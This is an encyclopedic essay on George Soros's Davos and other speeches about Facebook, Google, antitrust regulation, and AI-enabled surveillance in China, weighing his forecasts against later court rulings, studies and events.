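# George Soros's speeches on technology platforms, artificial intelligence and authoritarianism

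## The 2018 Davos speech on Facebook and Google

George Soros is a Hungarian-born American financier who made a fortune running a hedge fund and has given most of it away. He lived through the Nazi occupation of Hungary as a boy, left for London in 1947 as the Communists took power, and studied at the London School of Economics. He recalled in a 2009 lecture, *General Theory of Reflexivity*, that he chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor there.

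Most of what Soros has since said about politics draws on Popper's book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In another lecture, *Open Society* (2012), Soros retold Popper's argument that because nobody has perfect knowledge, a society with free speech and free elections is preferable to one whose rulers impose an ideology by force. Soros calls a society open if it is under the rule of law and the state protects individual freedom, and closed if the individual serves the rulers' interests. In *The Crisis of Global Capitalism* (2017), first published in 1998, he defined an open society as an imperfect society "always open to improvement".

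Soros founded and funds the Open Society Foundations (OSF), a network of grantmaking foundations that began in 1984 with one foundation in Communist Hungary. That foundation funded scholars and independent journals and, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Opening Former Communist Societies*, handed out copying machines across the country. Soros has given the network over $32 billion, and it spent $1.2 billion in 2024, according to an OSF fact sheet (2025).

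Soros used to host a dinner and speak about world affairs at the World Economic Forum, a meeting of business leaders and politicians held each January in Davos, Switzerland. On 25 January 2018, aged 87, he spoke there about North Korea, Donald Trump and the euro, but he spent about a third of the speech on what he called the "IT monopolies", chiefly Facebook and Google. His website carries the speech as *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2018).

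### Rising returns, and how many people are left

Soros granted that these companies had often been innovative and even liberating. But he said that companies profit by exploiting their environment, and that social media companies exploit the social environment as mining and oil companies exploit the physical one. He thought social media was the more nefarious case because the companies can influence how people think and behave without their knowledge.

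Soros attributed the companies' growth to the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190, so each newcomer adds more possible connections than the one before. This is roughly what Soros meant by "rising marginal returns". In oil, returns usually fall because drillers start with the deposits that are easiest to reach.

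He then called the effect "unsustainable". Facebook had taken eight and a half years to reach its first billion users and half that time to reach its second, he said, and "at this rate" it would run out of people to convert in less than three years.

Suppose the halving continues. The second billion took 4.25 years, so the third takes about 2.13, the fourth about 1.06, and all the billions still to come take, together,

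4.25 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 4.25 years.

Facebook announced in late June 2017 that it had reached two billion users. On this curve, it would have signed up everyone on Earth around the end of August 2021, and its number of users would have become infinite about a month later, by the end of September.

| Monthly users | If the halving had continued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | August 2019 | Spring 2023 |
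| 4 billion | September 2020 | Not reached by December 2023, when the published series ends |
| 5 billion | March 2021 | As above |
| 7 billion | August 2021 | As above |

Soros did not explain his calculation. If he was counting everyone in the world, the growth curve misses his deadline by about seven months. It fits better if he was counting only people with an internet connection. There were roughly four billion of them in 2018, though several hundred million lived in China, where the government blocks Facebook.

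The time Facebook took to add each billion users stopped halving immediately. Facebook reported 2.13 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, 2.80 billion at the end of 2020 and 3.07 billion at the end of 2023, after which Meta (the parent company's name since 2021) dropped the figure from its regular reports. Facebook added about 670 million users in the three years in which Soros projected it would run out of new ones, and about 270 million in the next three. Growth was nearly linear until 2020, at about the pace of the second billion, and then slowed.

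Soros was right that Facebook would run short of new users, but he expected it to happen too soon. He was further off in suggesting that this would matter much to the business, since Meta's revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2023. The explanation is in his own speech. He said that the companies had to expand their networks and also increase their share of users' attention, and a company that has run short of new users can still get more attention from the ones it has.

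### Attention, casinos and "the freedom of mind"

Soros said that advertisers are the platforms' true customers, and that users become more valuable to a platform's owner the more time they spend on it. Because of this incentive, he argued, social media companies "deliberately engineer addiction", which he said can be very harmful, particularly for adolescents. He compared the companies to casinos, which have learned to hook gamblers until they lose even money they do not have.

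Besides worrying about addiction, Soros thought the companies were inducing people to give up their autonomy. He said they stood to lose what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called "the freedom of mind". People who grow up without it may have difficulty getting it back, he said, and people who lack it are easy to manipulate. He believed that this had already played an important role in the 2016 American presidential election.

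Soros had worried about advertising's effect on the open society for years before his 2018 Davos speech. In his 2009 lecture *Open Society*, he argued that Popper had wrongly assumed people argue about politics to understand reality, when politicians argue to get elected. Soros called these the cognitive and manipulative functions of thinking. He traced the techniques of manipulation to the branding and advertising of the late nineteenth century, and concluded that an open society needs an explicit commitment to the truth. In 2009 he blamed paid political advertising and right-wing broadcasters, but by 2018 he saw Facebook and Google as a more powerful source of manipulation.

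Soros offered no evidence in the speech for the charge of addiction, and his comparison with casinos is weak. Facebook makes money by selling access to its users' time, so even the heaviest use doesn't bankrupt them as gambling can. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no disorder for social media use. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) and found that such use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. An average effect that small could still hide serious harm to a minority, but it is hard to reconcile with phones doing serious psychological harm to a whole generation.

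The best evidence for Soros's view came later, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They paid some American smartphone users to cut down on social media for a few weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their own screen time. The first group continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. The second group chose to limit their use, which suggests that they had been using social media more than they wanted to. Using a model, the economists attributed about 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That is a substantial amount of unwanted use, but it is much less serious than gambling that leads to financial ruin.

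Only the companies' internal records can show whether they acted "deliberately", and some are now coming out in litigation. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court refused to free Meta from orders to disclose communications about its research into young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

### Public utilities, and two kinds of competition law

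Apart from his concerns about addiction, Soros argued that Facebook and Google's market power justified regulation. He said the two companies controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue, and that publishers could not avoid the platforms and had to accept whatever terms they were offered. The companies claimed that they merely distributed information, which let them avoid taking responsibility for the content or paying for it. Soros argued that if they were distributors, their near-monopoly made them public utilities, which should face stricter rules to preserve competition, innovation and "fair and open universal access".

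Soros wanted both utility-style regulation and competition enforcement, which are somewhat at odds. Governments that regulate a water company usually accept its monopoly and police its terms, whereas competition authorities try to bring in rivals. It is also odd to call two companies a monopoly when together they hold a little over half of a market and, as Soros himself said, the giants were competing against each other.

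Soros called Facebook and Google a "menace" because he thought they were unwilling to protect society from the consequences of their actions, which left the job to regulators. He mentioned artificial intelligence once in this argument, when he said the companies could buy any start-up that might become a rival and were poised to dominate the new markets AI was opening up, "like driverless cars". He did not yet treat AI as a danger in its own right.

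Soros thought American regulators were too weak to resist the companies' political influence. He considered the European Union better placed because it had no platform giants of its own, and he thought it had the better law. As he described them, American enforcers focus on monopolies built by acquisition and measure harm by price increases for customers. Such harm is nearly impossible to prove when the service is free, and this measure leaves out the data that users hand over. EU law prohibits the abuse of monopoly power regardless of how a company gained it.

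The Android case illustrates the European test. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Google for requiring phone makers to install its search and browser apps if they wanted its app store. Google appealed for eight years and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Android* (2026) that regulators do not always have to prove that the conduct could shut out an equally efficient competitor, or work out how the market would have looked without it. Nor did they have to show that phone owners paid more. It was enough in this case that users tend to stay with preinstalled apps and that Google's terms were liable to restrict competition and raise barriers to entry.

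Soros drew the contrast too sharply on the American side. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to maintain a monopoly by excluding rivals, whether or not it bought any of them. American courts can also count worse quality or less innovation as harm, although higher prices are easier to prove. When a service is free to its users, someone else usually pays. In the government's case over Google's advertising technology, the software that sells space on websites, Google's policies overcharged publishers for connecting them to advertisers, as Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*. Soros's point holds better for the people who use the services. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, blames the same monopoly for harms that a court cannot easily put a figure on, including losses of privacy, more disinformation and a narrower range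 of viewpoints online.

### "Their days are numbered"

Soros told the dinner that it was only a matter of time before the American platforms lost their global dominance. He said regulation and taxation would be "their undoing", and Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who was then the EU's competition commissioner, would be "their nemesis". Bloomberg News' *George Soros says Trump administration is 'danger to the world'* reported that a year earlier he had expected the stock market rally to end soon, after which American shares rose by almost 30%. It also reported that his family office had recently owned small stakes in Facebook and Google. Facebook had no comment, but its executives soon had staff look into his financial interests.

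Vestager fined Google three times, for a total of about €8.25 billion. The courts upheld the shopping fine, reduced and then upheld the Android fine, and annulled the third. When she left the Commission in late 2024, Google was as dominant in search as when she took office.

Her more lasting contribution may be the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed during her tenure. It sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", so officials no longer have to build each abuse case from scratch. In July 2026 the Commission used it to fine Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers' ability to tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission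 fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The investigation took 28 months, which is quick compared with the Android case. A week earlier, in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission had ordered Google to give rival search engines access to its search data and rival AI services equal access to Android's features.

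This enforcement looks much like the utility regulation Soros asked for, but not like the companies' undoing. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts Google's EU competition fines at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, while its parent, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone. The Commission has already praised Google's "substantial progress", and The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) judged further fines unlikely. Enforcement has also had diplomatic consequences that Soros did not foresee. Washington was preparing new tariffs as the decision came out, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

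Taxation has had less effect. France introduced a 3% levy on large digital companies' revenue in 2019, and Britain introduced a 2% levy in 2020. Canada dropped its own levy in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with the United States.

Soros had said that US enforcers were equipped to challenge acquisitions but would struggle with free services. The results of the American cases were nearly the opposite. The government won both of its cases over Google's conduct, in search in 2024 and in advertising technology in 2025, but lost the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

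The federal government's antitrust wins against Google have not broken up the company. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell any of its advertising business, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported. She instead ordered Google to connect its tools with competitors' products and to share data, which the Department of Justice (2026) called "substantial relief". The judge in the search case had also refused a break-up. Including the Meta case, the federal agencies are "0-3" in trying to split up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

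Little of this is final. In the search case, the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the verdict thrown out. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported. Google is also appealing in the advertising case.

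Google's defence, that people use it because it is good, is also the best general objection to the monopoly label. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers wrote in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Even Vaheesan (2026), who thinks the remedies far too weak, agrees in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google first captured search by making a superior tool. But the search case was about how Google stayed on top, partly by paying to be the default on other companies' devices, and those payments are hard to explain if the product wins on merit alone.

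Meta's stronger answer is that the market the FTC described no longer exists. The company told the appeals court that posts by friends now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The rest is mostly the kind of material people also watch on TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg accepted in 2025 that Meta is not a monopoly now, and the FTC is trying to revive its case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Soros spoke in January 2018, and TikTok did not absorb Musical.ly, a Shanghai company's app that was already popular with American teenagers, until that August, so the ruling does not quite refute him. It does suggest that Facebook's hold on its market loosened because a Chinese competitor appeared.

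### The Chinese temptation

Soros saw an "even more alarming prospect" in China and Russia. He said authoritarian states could ally with the data-rich IT monopolies, combining corporate and state surveillance in a web of control beyond anything Huxley or Orwell imagined. When he quoted this warning a year later, he described the alliance as already emerging. Chinese companies were the obvious partners, since Beijing protects them as national champions, companies that a government shelters and promotes to serve national aims. But he thought American companies were also "already tempted to compromise themselves" to enter the Chinese and Russian markets. AFP's *Soros to Google and Facebook* (2018) reported this as an unqualified prediction that they would compromise themselves.

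Soros's warning about temptation was more accurate than his audience could have known, because Google had already been working for several months on a censored search app for the Chinese market. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010 rather than keep censoring results. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google engineers had been developing the app, code-named Dragonfly, since the spring of 2017. It would have blocked searches about human rights and peaceful protest, and a prototype linked each user's searches to a phone number, which is close to the fusion of corporate and state surveillance that Soros had described.

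Google never launched Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and in July 2019 a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Soros had expected regulators to restrain the technology companies, but in this case most of the pressure came from journalists and Google's own staff, who could act only because someone inside the company leaked the plans.

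## The 2019 Davos speech on AI and Xi Jinping's China

Soros spoke again at his Davos dinner on 24 January 2019, mainly to warn about the "instruments of control" that machine learning and artificial intelligence could give repressive regimes. These are technologies that let a state watch, assess and steer its population. He concentrated on China and its leader, Xi Jinping, and did not name Facebook or Google.

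Soros linked the two speeches by quoting his earlier warning about authoritarian states and the IT monopolies, but he misquoted it. In January 2018 he had said there "could be" an alliance between them. In 2019 he quoted himself as having said that one "is emerging". He had already revised the passage in a February 2018 essay, *Threat to Society and Security*, where he dropped "could be" and the mention of Aldous Huxley, leaving only George Orwell, but still placed the alliance "on the horizon". The 2019 version was milder on one point, changing his description of state surveillance from "already developed" to "already developing".

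The misquotation makes a possibility sound like something Soros had already observed. He said a lot had happened since his last speech, but he gave no example of a platform company and an authoritarian state combining their surveillance. Google's Dragonfly project, which had been in the news for five months, would have been an obvious example.

### The social credit system

Soros thought that totalitarian control in China would work through what he called the social credit system. The state would gather all the available information about a person in a central database, algorithms would use it to determine whether that person posed a threat to the one-party state, and officials would then treat the person accordingly. He said the system would subordinate the individual's fate to the interests of the one-party state, which is close to his definition of a closed society.

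Soros acknowledged that the social credit system was "not yet fully operational". He said some Chinese people found it attractive because it offered services they lacked and could protect law-abiding citizens. He didn't explain how an algorithm would identify a threat, or what would happen to the people it flagged.

China's social credit system is a set of government programmes that record the conduct of people and firms and reward or penalise them for it. Its main purpose is to enforce existing laws and regulations, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China. For example, courts blacklist people who refuse to pay their debts, which bars them from buying plane tickets.

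During the COVID-19 pandemic, some cities went further and blacklisted people who refused to wear a mask or take a test. But The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* found that officials rarely integrated such schemes or expanded them widely. It also describes Sesame Credit, a three-digit personal score that a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba introduced in 2015. The subsidiary calculated it partly from people's shopping habits, as a substitute for the credit histories that most Chinese people didn't have.

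Many Western accounts described these schemes as a single national score for every citizen. China has no such score in 2026, according to MS Advisory, a consultancy for foreign businesses there. Soros never said it did, but he was wrong about the system's purpose. He described a programme that mostly punishes unpaid debts and regulatory violations as one for finding political enemies.

The government published a draft national law for the social credit system in November 2022, but the legislature had still not enacted it in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The draft left "credit" and other key terms undefined, and 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* called it thoroughly patchworked.

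Recent work has mostly concerned companies. A national standard for a company's "Comprehensive Score" took effect in June 2025, although the scores remain specific to each region (Zumholz, *Comprehensive Score*, 2025). New rules on how companies can clear their records followed in April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. The same spring, China's cabinet published the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which aims at a unified national evaluation, so China may eventually have something like a single score for businesses.

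Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, would have been a better example for Soros. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data and flags people as security threats. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how the platform has contributed to mass detention. The platform closely matches Soros's three steps. Human Rights Watch had published a report on it eleven months before he spoke, but he did not mention Xinjiang.

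The platform also required less artificial intelligence than Soros's description suggests. Sania and colleagues report that it uses advanced computer vision to collect information, but that simple rules determine whom the police detain. A government can do great harm with such rules if it has enough data and there are no independent courts.

### The asymmetry claim

The social credit system was Soros's example of a more general claim, that AI helps repressive regimes more than it helps open societies. He gave the argument for this asymmetry claim in pieces. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

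1. AI gives states powerful new instruments of control.
2. Authoritarian regimes use whatever instruments they have to stay in power.
3. Open societies exist to protect individual freedom, so they need to regulate the companies that make these instruments.
4. Authoritarian regimes can declare the same companies national champions, which helps them catch up with foreign rivals and even surpass them.
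5. Therefore, AI gives authoritarian regimes an inherent advantage over open societies.

Soros claimed both that these instruments serve repression at home and that they endanger open societies abroad, but he argued the first point much more fully. He described a mechanism for repression, the database and its algorithms, but mostly just repeated that the instruments pose a "mortal threat" to open societies.

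Soros's point about national champions doesn't fill the gap in his argument, because an open society can lose a market to a Chinese company and still be open. He added that Chinese dominance of 5G mobile networks would be a security risk, that Beijing wanted to dictate the rules of the digital economy through its hold on the developing world, and that authoritarian regimes might learn from each other. He gave each of these points a sentence or two. He left out what may be the best argument, that open societies could be tempted to use the same instruments on their own citizens.

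### Does AI strengthen repression at home?

The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

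It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the police's control. They used local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day to predict when a prefecture was likely to have unrest. Then they checked whether prefectures that already owned more facial recognition had less unrest than predicted.

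A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition reduced the effect of weather that favors protests by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no such effect either, which counts against the explanation that well-run or high-tech cities have fewer protests anyway. The main estimate is somewhat imprecise and just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis.

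The study also supports part of what Soros said about national champions. Two years after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced 48.6% more software than would otherwise be expected, including commercial software. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. But the economists attribute this to government demand and data, whereas Soros emphasised freedom from regulation. Democracies can also create such demand, and the economists cite American military research, which led to the internet.

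Beraja and colleagues say they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study also includes no democracies, so it supports the thesis about repression at home but does not show that autocracies gain more from AI than open societies do.

China also restrains its AI companies in ways that Soros's argument leaves out. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety methods could help censors, explains that rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or government authority. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten language models with requests that were identical except for the country involved. The Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China. Whether a request would help people organise affected their refusals more than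 whether it criticised the government, and they resisted helping even with peaceful pro-government rallies.

This censorship was clumsy. The Chinese models also refused some harmless criticism, and the strictest models weren't the hardest to trick. An authoritarian government that wants both useful AI and political control has to accept some of these flaws, so its national champions are not as free as Soros implied.

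### Does it endanger open societies abroad?

The same four economists also studied whether China exports its methods. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

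| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals as the other countries, though this count doesn't measure the size of the deals. But weak democracies and autocracies got about a quarter of their deals from China, compared with about 9% for strong democracies, and were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no similar pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies, and no significant political bias in American exports of surveillance AI.

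Democratic institutions tended to weaken in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Writing for the New Zealand site interest.co.nz, the economists described the imports and the decline as a "joint outcome" of a regime's pursuit of control; they did not conclude that the technology caused the decline. They found no erosion of electoral institutions when strong democracies bought Chinese systems. These findings make Soros's warning plausible for fragile democracies but are poor evidence of a mortal threat to established ones.

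Surveillance can also cross borders without any sale. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to promotional material the users drafted with ChatGPT, the tool's output could go to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests overseas. An American company supplied the AI, apparently without knowing it, so restricting Chinese companies would not have helped.

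### Surveillance in democracies

Soros assumed that open societies would restrain the makers of these instruments. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, including four from countries classed as democracies in the sources they used, and found weak oversight in democracies and autocracies alike. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition, governed by a patchwork of recommendations instead of a dedicated law. The American company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and informal data sharing has let federal agencies get around state restrictions.

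Of the six systems, officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's, which looked for welfare fraud. Its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch, and the city dropped it after a series of bias audits. By contrast, Moscow introduced facial recognition as a way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

These six systems suggest that democracies are less held back by their scruples than Soros thought, and therefore more exposed to their own governments' misuse of such systems. But the six were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such abuses are in each kind of country. Amsterdam's advantage was that its officials tested the system, published the results and were able to stop it.

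### Soros changes his mind about China

In January 2018 Soros had said it was important to embed China in the institutions of global governance because this might help to avoid a world war. A year later he said that Xi's behaviour had changed his opinion. He now wanted the United States to stop waging a trade war with "practically the whole world" and focus on China. He also wanted it to "crack down" on the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE instead of letting them off lightly.

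Chandler (2019) observed in *At Davos, a Tale of Two Chinas* that this put Soros in "remarkable alignment" with Donald Trump on China, although a year earlier Soros had accused Trump of wanting to establish a mafia state. Soros still expected Trump to make concessions to Beijing and declare victory. But he got much of what he had asked for on Huawei in May 2019, when the Trump administration put the company on a trade blacklist that required American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it.

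Soros distinguished between Xi and the Chinese people, whom he called "our main source of hope". He had tried to work with Chinese reformers before, through a foundation he opened in China in 1986, but the security police gained control of it, and he closed it shortly before the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. In 2019 he placed his hopes in business leaders, who might turn against Xi if the economy declined, and in a political elite willing to follow a Confucian tradition in which advisers speak out against the emperor at the risk of exile or execution.

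He had thin evidence for this, relying on what some China experts had told him and on a rumour that senior Communists had rebuked Xi at a seaside meeting the previous summer. His hope was also hard to reconcile with his warning that a working social credit system would give Xi "total control over the people", since a ruler with total control has little to fear from outspoken advisers. Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022.

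The day after the speech, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that such remarks were "meaningless and not worth refuting", according to Reuters' *China says Soros criticism of Xi is meaningless* (2019). NDTV reported that she also said it was clear who was "opening doors and building roads" and who was building walls. She was presumably referring to China's infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, which Soros had criticised for burdening poorer countries with debt, and to Trump's planned barrier on the Mexican border.

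## Later remarks, from Facebook and Trump to generative AI

Soros held his next Davos dinner on 23 January 2020. In his prepared remarks he said that Xi was eager to "use artificial intelligence to achieve total control over his people", according to *George Soros In His Own Words* (Burton and Porzecanski, 2020). But he angered Facebook with his answer to a question about whether the company was behaving more responsibly than it had in 2016. He said it was not, and that he thought "a kind of informal mutual assistance operation or agreement" was developing, in which Facebook would work to re-elect Donald Trump and Trump would protect Facebook, according to *George Soros to start $1 billion university to fight authoritarianism* (Burton, 2020).

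### The evidence for a pact with Trump

Soros set out his evidence eight days later in a New York Times article, *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook* (2020). Facebook had placed staff inside Trump's 2016 campaign to improve his advertising, and the campaign's digital director said this gave Trump the edge. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Trump at the White House in September 2019, and Trump later spoke warmly of him. Facebook had also decided not to fact-check politicians' advertisements, and had hired "a right-wing figure" to help manage its news tab.

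This is thin evidence for an agreement. Facebook offered Hillary Clinton's campaign the same embedded staff, as Soros acknowledged, and her campaign turned them down. He also admitted that nobody outside the White House meeting knew what Zuckerberg had said there. In the article itself he made a weaker claim, which could easily be true without any agreement. He wrote that Trump and Zuckerberg realised their interests were aligned, since Trump wanted to win elections and Zuckerberg wanted to make money.

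A Facebook spokesperson said the idea that the company favoured any politician or party "runs counter to our values and the facts", according to Fox Business' *Facebook says Soros allegations 'wrong' after Zuckerberg criticism*. The Next Web's *George Soros* (2020) recounts that Facebook's policy chief had already admitted in 2018 that the company hired a public relations firm to attack Soros, although Zuckerberg said he learned of this from the press.

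Soros repeated the charge in February 2020 in a letter to the Financial Times, where Zuckerberg had just called for more oversight of technology companies. He told Zuckerberg to stop "piously arguing for government regulation", as The Independent reported. Soros had wanted regulation himself since 2018, but he thought Facebook could stop running political advertisements without waiting for it. In both the article and the letter, Soros said that Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, should lose control of the company. He didn't explain who could take it from them, given that Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg still runs the company, and Sandberg stepped down as chief operating officer in 2022.

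Soros also blamed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which American courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He argued that Facebook is a publisher and should be accountable for its content. His remedy doesn't match his complaint very well, because without Section 230 people could sue Facebook over unlawful posts, such as defamatory ones, but most political lies are lawful in the United States. Federal law even forbids television stations from censoring candidates' advertisements.

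Trump attacked the same law four months later. After Twitter added a fact-checking link to his posts about postal voting, he signed an executive order meant to narrow the protection, and said that social media companies would "not be able to keep their liability shield", according to Fortune (2020). The order is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect Facebook, as is the FTC's monopoly case against the company, which began in December 2020, while Trump was still president. Facebook began labelling and down-ranking politicians' posts in 2020 and removed Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, as Haan (2021) describes in *Facebook and Politicians' Speech*.

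Soros feared that Facebook would win the election for Trump, but Trump lost. A large experiment has since tested the remedy Soros proposed in the letter. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on turnout, views of the candidates or polarisation. One reason may be that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, and asked for money more often than they tried to persuade. Allcott and colleagues note that advertisements may have more effect earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised election.

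In a companion experiment, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested the effect of Facebook as a whole, not just its advertisements, by having some users deactivate their accounts. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold they had set in advance. Both experiments compared individual users, so they could not measure effects Facebook had on the whole country at once, such as changes in what journalists covered.

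### Meta's dealings with Trump since 2024

Soros's description fits the second Trump administration much better than the first. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* begins in August 2024, when Politico reported that Trump threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison in a forthcoming book. By early 2025 Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme, given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. Trump had suggested resolving the lawsuit when Zuckerberg came to dinner, according to Fortune (2025).

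Trump has helped Meta in return. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, days after Zuckerberg raised the subject with him at the White House. In March 2026 he named Zuckerberg to his council of science and technology advisers. In August 2026, when the White House was considering a national AI regulator, Trump called Zuckerberg, who objected to the plan and argued that any appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Zuckerberg also helped shape the AI industry's pledge at the White House in September, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026).

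The two men have clearly done each other favours. But Trump's threat came before most of Meta's concessions, so they look at least as much like appeasement as partnership. Zuckerberg himself said he ended fact-checking to promote free expression and reduce moderation errors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Trump's protection is also incomplete. In January 2026 the FTC appealed against its defeat in the monopoly case and promised that the "Trump-Vance FTC" would keep fighting Meta. Congress is also wary of AI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* (2026).

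Soros was right that a president and a platform owner have a lot to offer each other, and he noticed it several years before they made much use of it. None of this, however, is evidence that he was right about 2020.

### Why Soros expected Xi to fail

In January 2022 Soros spoke about China at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. His website carries the speech as *George Soros on China* (2022). In that speech, and again when he returned to Davos that May, he said that AI is neutral in theory but "asymmetric" in practice, because it is particularly good at producing instruments of control. He added that Covid-19 had helped repressive regimes by making it legitimate to use personal data to control the public.

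An episode in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou soon illustrated his point about Covid-19. In June 2022 officials there turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which stopped them from travelling even though they weren't ill. The customers had lost access to their savings, and some had come to protest. The city punished five officials after a national outcry, so even in China this use of the codes was not entirely legitimate.

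Soros again contrasted China's support for its national champions with American hesitation. The US government has since become less hesitant. In early 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that the new administration was "proud of our leading companies" and wanted American technology to win, the NZ Herald reported.

After listing China's advantages, Soros argued that Xi would fail anyway. He said at Hoover that Xi had "tried to impose total control but he failed", because he ruled by intimidation and nobody dared to tell him what he did not want to hear. At Davos in May, Soros extended the argument to Vladimir Putin. Putin had expected Ukrainians to welcome his army as liberators, and his soldiers had brought dress uniforms for a victory parade.

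Soros drew several forecasts from this.

| Forecast in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Xi may not get a third term | He became party leader again in October 2022 and president again in March 2023 |
| The Politburo may not let him choose its next members freely | His allies filled its seven-member Standing Committee |
| The zero-Covid policy "can't possibly be sustained" | China abandoned it in December 2022 |
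| Xi will "never" reverse course on it | He did so about two weeks after street protests began |
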